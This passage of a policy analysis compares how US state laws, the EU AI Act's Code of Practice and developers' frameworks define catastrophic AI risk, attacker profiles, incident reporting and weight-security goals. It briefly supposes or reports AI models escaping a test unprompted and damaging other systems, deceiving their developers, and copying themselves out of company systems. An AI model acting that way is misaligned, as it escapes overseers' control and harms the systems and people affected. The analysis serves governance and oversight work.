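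The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The main differences concern enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and each repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write rules and, from 2028, publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the 50-person figure.

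New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Misuse always involves another person, the attacker. The law's central definition omits the attacker, but a developer could use this clause to argue that the attacker is responsible, though the argument might not succeed.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of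 deaths.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign it must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

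For weapons and cyber offence, the Code mentions "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. These phrases fit the novices and experts in the developers' thresholds fairly well, since a novice mainly needs lower barriers and an expert may want a more destructive weapon. The Code doesn't specify the education or budget of either.

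### Scale, causation and probability

California's law sets a much lower minimum harm than some developers' thresholds do. An attack that killed 51 people would count as catastrophic under the law but would fall far short of the harms Anthropic describes. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

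The legal test of causation is also easier to meet than Anthropic's upper threshold. A model that only speeds up a funded team's work on a new weapon stays below that threshold, but it could still "materially contribute" to the deaths if the team used the weapon. Similarly, OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that give experts minor help with a known weapon, but such help could also contribute materially to deaths under California's definition, which doesn't distinguish between known and new weapons.

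OpenAI's threshold is stricter in other respects. A model reaches the High level if it enables a novice to create a known threat, even if the likely attack would kill only ten people. Developers can therefore cross their own thresholds without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or pose such a risk without crossing their thresholds.

The laws come closest to filling the gap in the developers' thresholds where they deal with probability. Whether a risk is "material" should depend on how many people would attempt an attack. If each attempt with the model's help has a one in 1,000 chance of killing more than 50 people, 1,000 attempts a year would lead to about one such attack a year, and ten attempts a year to about one a century. Most people would call the first risk material, but they might disagree about whether the second is.

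The duty that California bases on the definition leaves out this factor. A developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It can define those thresholds in terms of a novice or an expert without having to estimate how often either would attack.

The EU's Code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity. An appendix lists possible sources of risk, including the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Number and motivation largely determine the attack rate, so this is the clearest official request for the missing information. But the Commission accepts an estimate as vague as "unlikely", and companies' risk tiers must still refer to what the model can do.

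### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the instruments differ. In one, a chemistry graduate makes a known chemical weapon with a model's help and kills 60 people in a single attack. In another, a funded team of scientists uses a model to develop a new biological weapon, stores it and harms nobody. In the third, a model breaks out of a test without anyone instructing it to and does $2 billion of damage to other companies' systems.

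| Case | California and New York | EU Code | Developers' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate, 60 deaths | Covered, if the model's expert-level help contributed materially | Covered, as lower barriers to entry | OpenAI's High level, and probably Anthropic's for known weapons |
| Expert team, no deaths | Covered as a risk, but with no incident to report | Covered, as greater potential impact | OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's CB 3 scenarios; Anthropic's only if the model replaced a scarce specialist |
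| Model acting alone | Covered | Covered, as loss of control | No attacker profile, but thresholds for autonomous cyber attacks or misaligned models may apply |

California's definition suits the graduate's attack best, because officials can count the dead without deciding whether the attacker was a novice. But they can count only after the attack, and until then the public depends on the developer's own thresholds to identify the danger. The count also depends partly on luck. If ambulances had arrived sooner and 40 people had died, with few serious injuries, the model would have given the same help and OpenAI's threshold would still apply, but the attack would have fallen outside California's definition.

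Even with a correct count, a developer can't report an attack until it learns that the attacker used its model. That may be difficult if the attacker used an account under a false name or ran the model on their own computer.

A law that defines catastrophe by its outcome can still apply before that outcome occurs. California's law defines a catastrophic *risk*, so a developer should consider the expert team in advance if mass casualties are foreseeable. The reporting rules are less helpful. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise the risk. If a developer discovered the team's stockpile before anyone used it, none of these categories would apply, though the developer could still report it to the police voluntarily.

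Under the EU's Code, the same discovery might count as a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss can require a company to reassess its framework early if it suggests the risk from the company's models is unacceptable. The attacker profiles are also useful here if the team resembles one of them.

The lack of an attacker in the legal definitions is an advantage when a model acts alone. California's law covers both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control, so nobody has to identify a person with bad intentions. Smaller incidents are harder to classify. A model could break out of a test, as in the Hugging Face incident, and cause $10 million of damage but no injuries. California would require the developer to report this only if the model had used "deceptive techniques" against the developer and materially increased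 catastrophic risk, and exploiting a software flaw to escape a test isn't clearly deception.

### Two documents at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to the laws by writing a second framework alongside their voluntary one. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

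The result combines wording from three sources. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California, and much of the description of weapons and cyber risks closely follows the EU's Code. The novice and the expert come from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The definition therefore doesn't specify an attacker, but the tiers a few pages later depend on one. OpenAI doesn't show how it got from the definition to the tiers, for instance by estimating how many novices would have to attempt an attack before 50 deaths became a material risk.

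OpenAI's figures also differ slightly from those in California's law. OpenAI mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 100 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This may matter little, because OpenAI presents the figures as examples of what its definition includes. In the middle tier for cyber offence, OpenAI describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", a type of attacker that its Preparedness Framework does not include.

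Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", according to a footnote, and leaves laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic said when announcing its Frontier Compliance Framework that it covered cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The weapons thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, cover only chemical and biological threats.

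California can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework, and a developer that materially changes this framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has designated its compliance document as the framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. When it rewrote the attacker in the policy's upper weapons threshold in May, it therefore presumably had to justify the change under this law only if it also changed the compliance document. The voluntary policy is still subject to California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

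There is a good argument for keeping the two documents separate. A company that worries mainly about pandemics shouldn't have to reorganise its whole policy around attacks that kill 51 people, and a legal document has to meet the requirements of several governments. But outsiders must then compare both documents to learn which attackers a company takes seriously.

The new laws haven't yet made the frameworks precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

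### The attacker in the EU's security rules

The EU's Code contains something close to a design basis threat for the theft of model weights. Each company that signs it must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects.

The Code's glossary sets a minimum for the outside attacker. The company must assume a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyber attacks but no access to the company. This profile resembles the third of RAND's five classes of thief. It specifies the attackers' numbers, skill, time, money and equipment, and none of the developers' chemical and biological profiles covers all five.

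The Commission's list of insiders includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company can't leave insiders out of its goal altogether. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard, which predates the Code, excluded many of them.

Each company therefore writes only part of its Security Goal. Groups chaired by independent experts drafted the Code and set a minimum that companies can't go below, but each company decides what to add. One company could include state hackers and another could decide that it doesn't expect them. Comparable nuclear plants in the United States all have the same assumed attacker.

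The Code's duty to defeat the attacker is weaker than the one in nuclear security. Companies must take "appropriate" measures to meet the security goal, whereas the NRC requires "high assurance". They must explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet the goal and send it any available reports from independent security reviews. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year, but nobody has to check the assumed team of ten professionals against current intelligence about attackers. The Code also doesn't make governments responsible for defending against stronger attackers.

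The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. A nuclear operator has no such exemption, because an attack on the plant would be just as harmful even if the attacker could get radioactive material elsewhere.

The goal also covers only theft and other unauthorised access to the model. For misuse by customers, the Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreak attempts, but it doesn't describe the attackers. Regulators have thus reproduced an imbalance found in the developers' own documents, which describe thieves more fully than misusers.

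A company must describe its Security Goal in its report to the AI Office, but outsiders may not learn which thieves it has chosen to guard against. In its public Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists measures against insiders and says it protects its assets from unauthorised access, but it doesn't describe an outside attacker.

### Counting casualties or testing volunteers

The main strength of California's approach is that it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker correctly. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were trained scientists who wanted a known weapon, so they fitted most of the developers' attacker profiles badly. Under SB 53, their training would not matter. A model that could give such a group expert-level help with sarin would pose a catastrophic risk if mass casualties were foreseeable and the help contributed materially. The definition also applies equally to every large developer,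 whereas the meaning of "expert" varies between companies.

These laws are less clear than their numerical thresholds make them seem. It is easy to check whether a death toll exceeds 50, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a model contributed materially or a person's oversight was meaningful. A single threshold also puts a gas attack that kills 51 people in the same category as a pandemic, although the two call for very different safeguards.

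Researchers can run an uplift trial with people who fit an attacker profile before anyone gets hurt. Because they can't reproduce an outcome such as more than 50 deaths in an experiment, a developer that starts from the outcome still has to assume who would cause it, as Meta does in its scenarios. Lawmakers left the attacker out of the definition, so in practice developers choose which attacker to assume.

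A federal law could make the choice more visible. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends that such a law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, although Anthropic chose not to adopt a definition in its own policy. Developers would have to publish the threat models they track and explain how their models' capabilities relate to those threats. An independent evaluator would then publish its own view of the risk.

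To judge the risk of more than 50 deaths, an evaluator must assume how many people will attempt an attack. Anthropic doesn't propose that anyone publish this number, but its proposal would leave the evaluator largely free to do so, except for confidential information.
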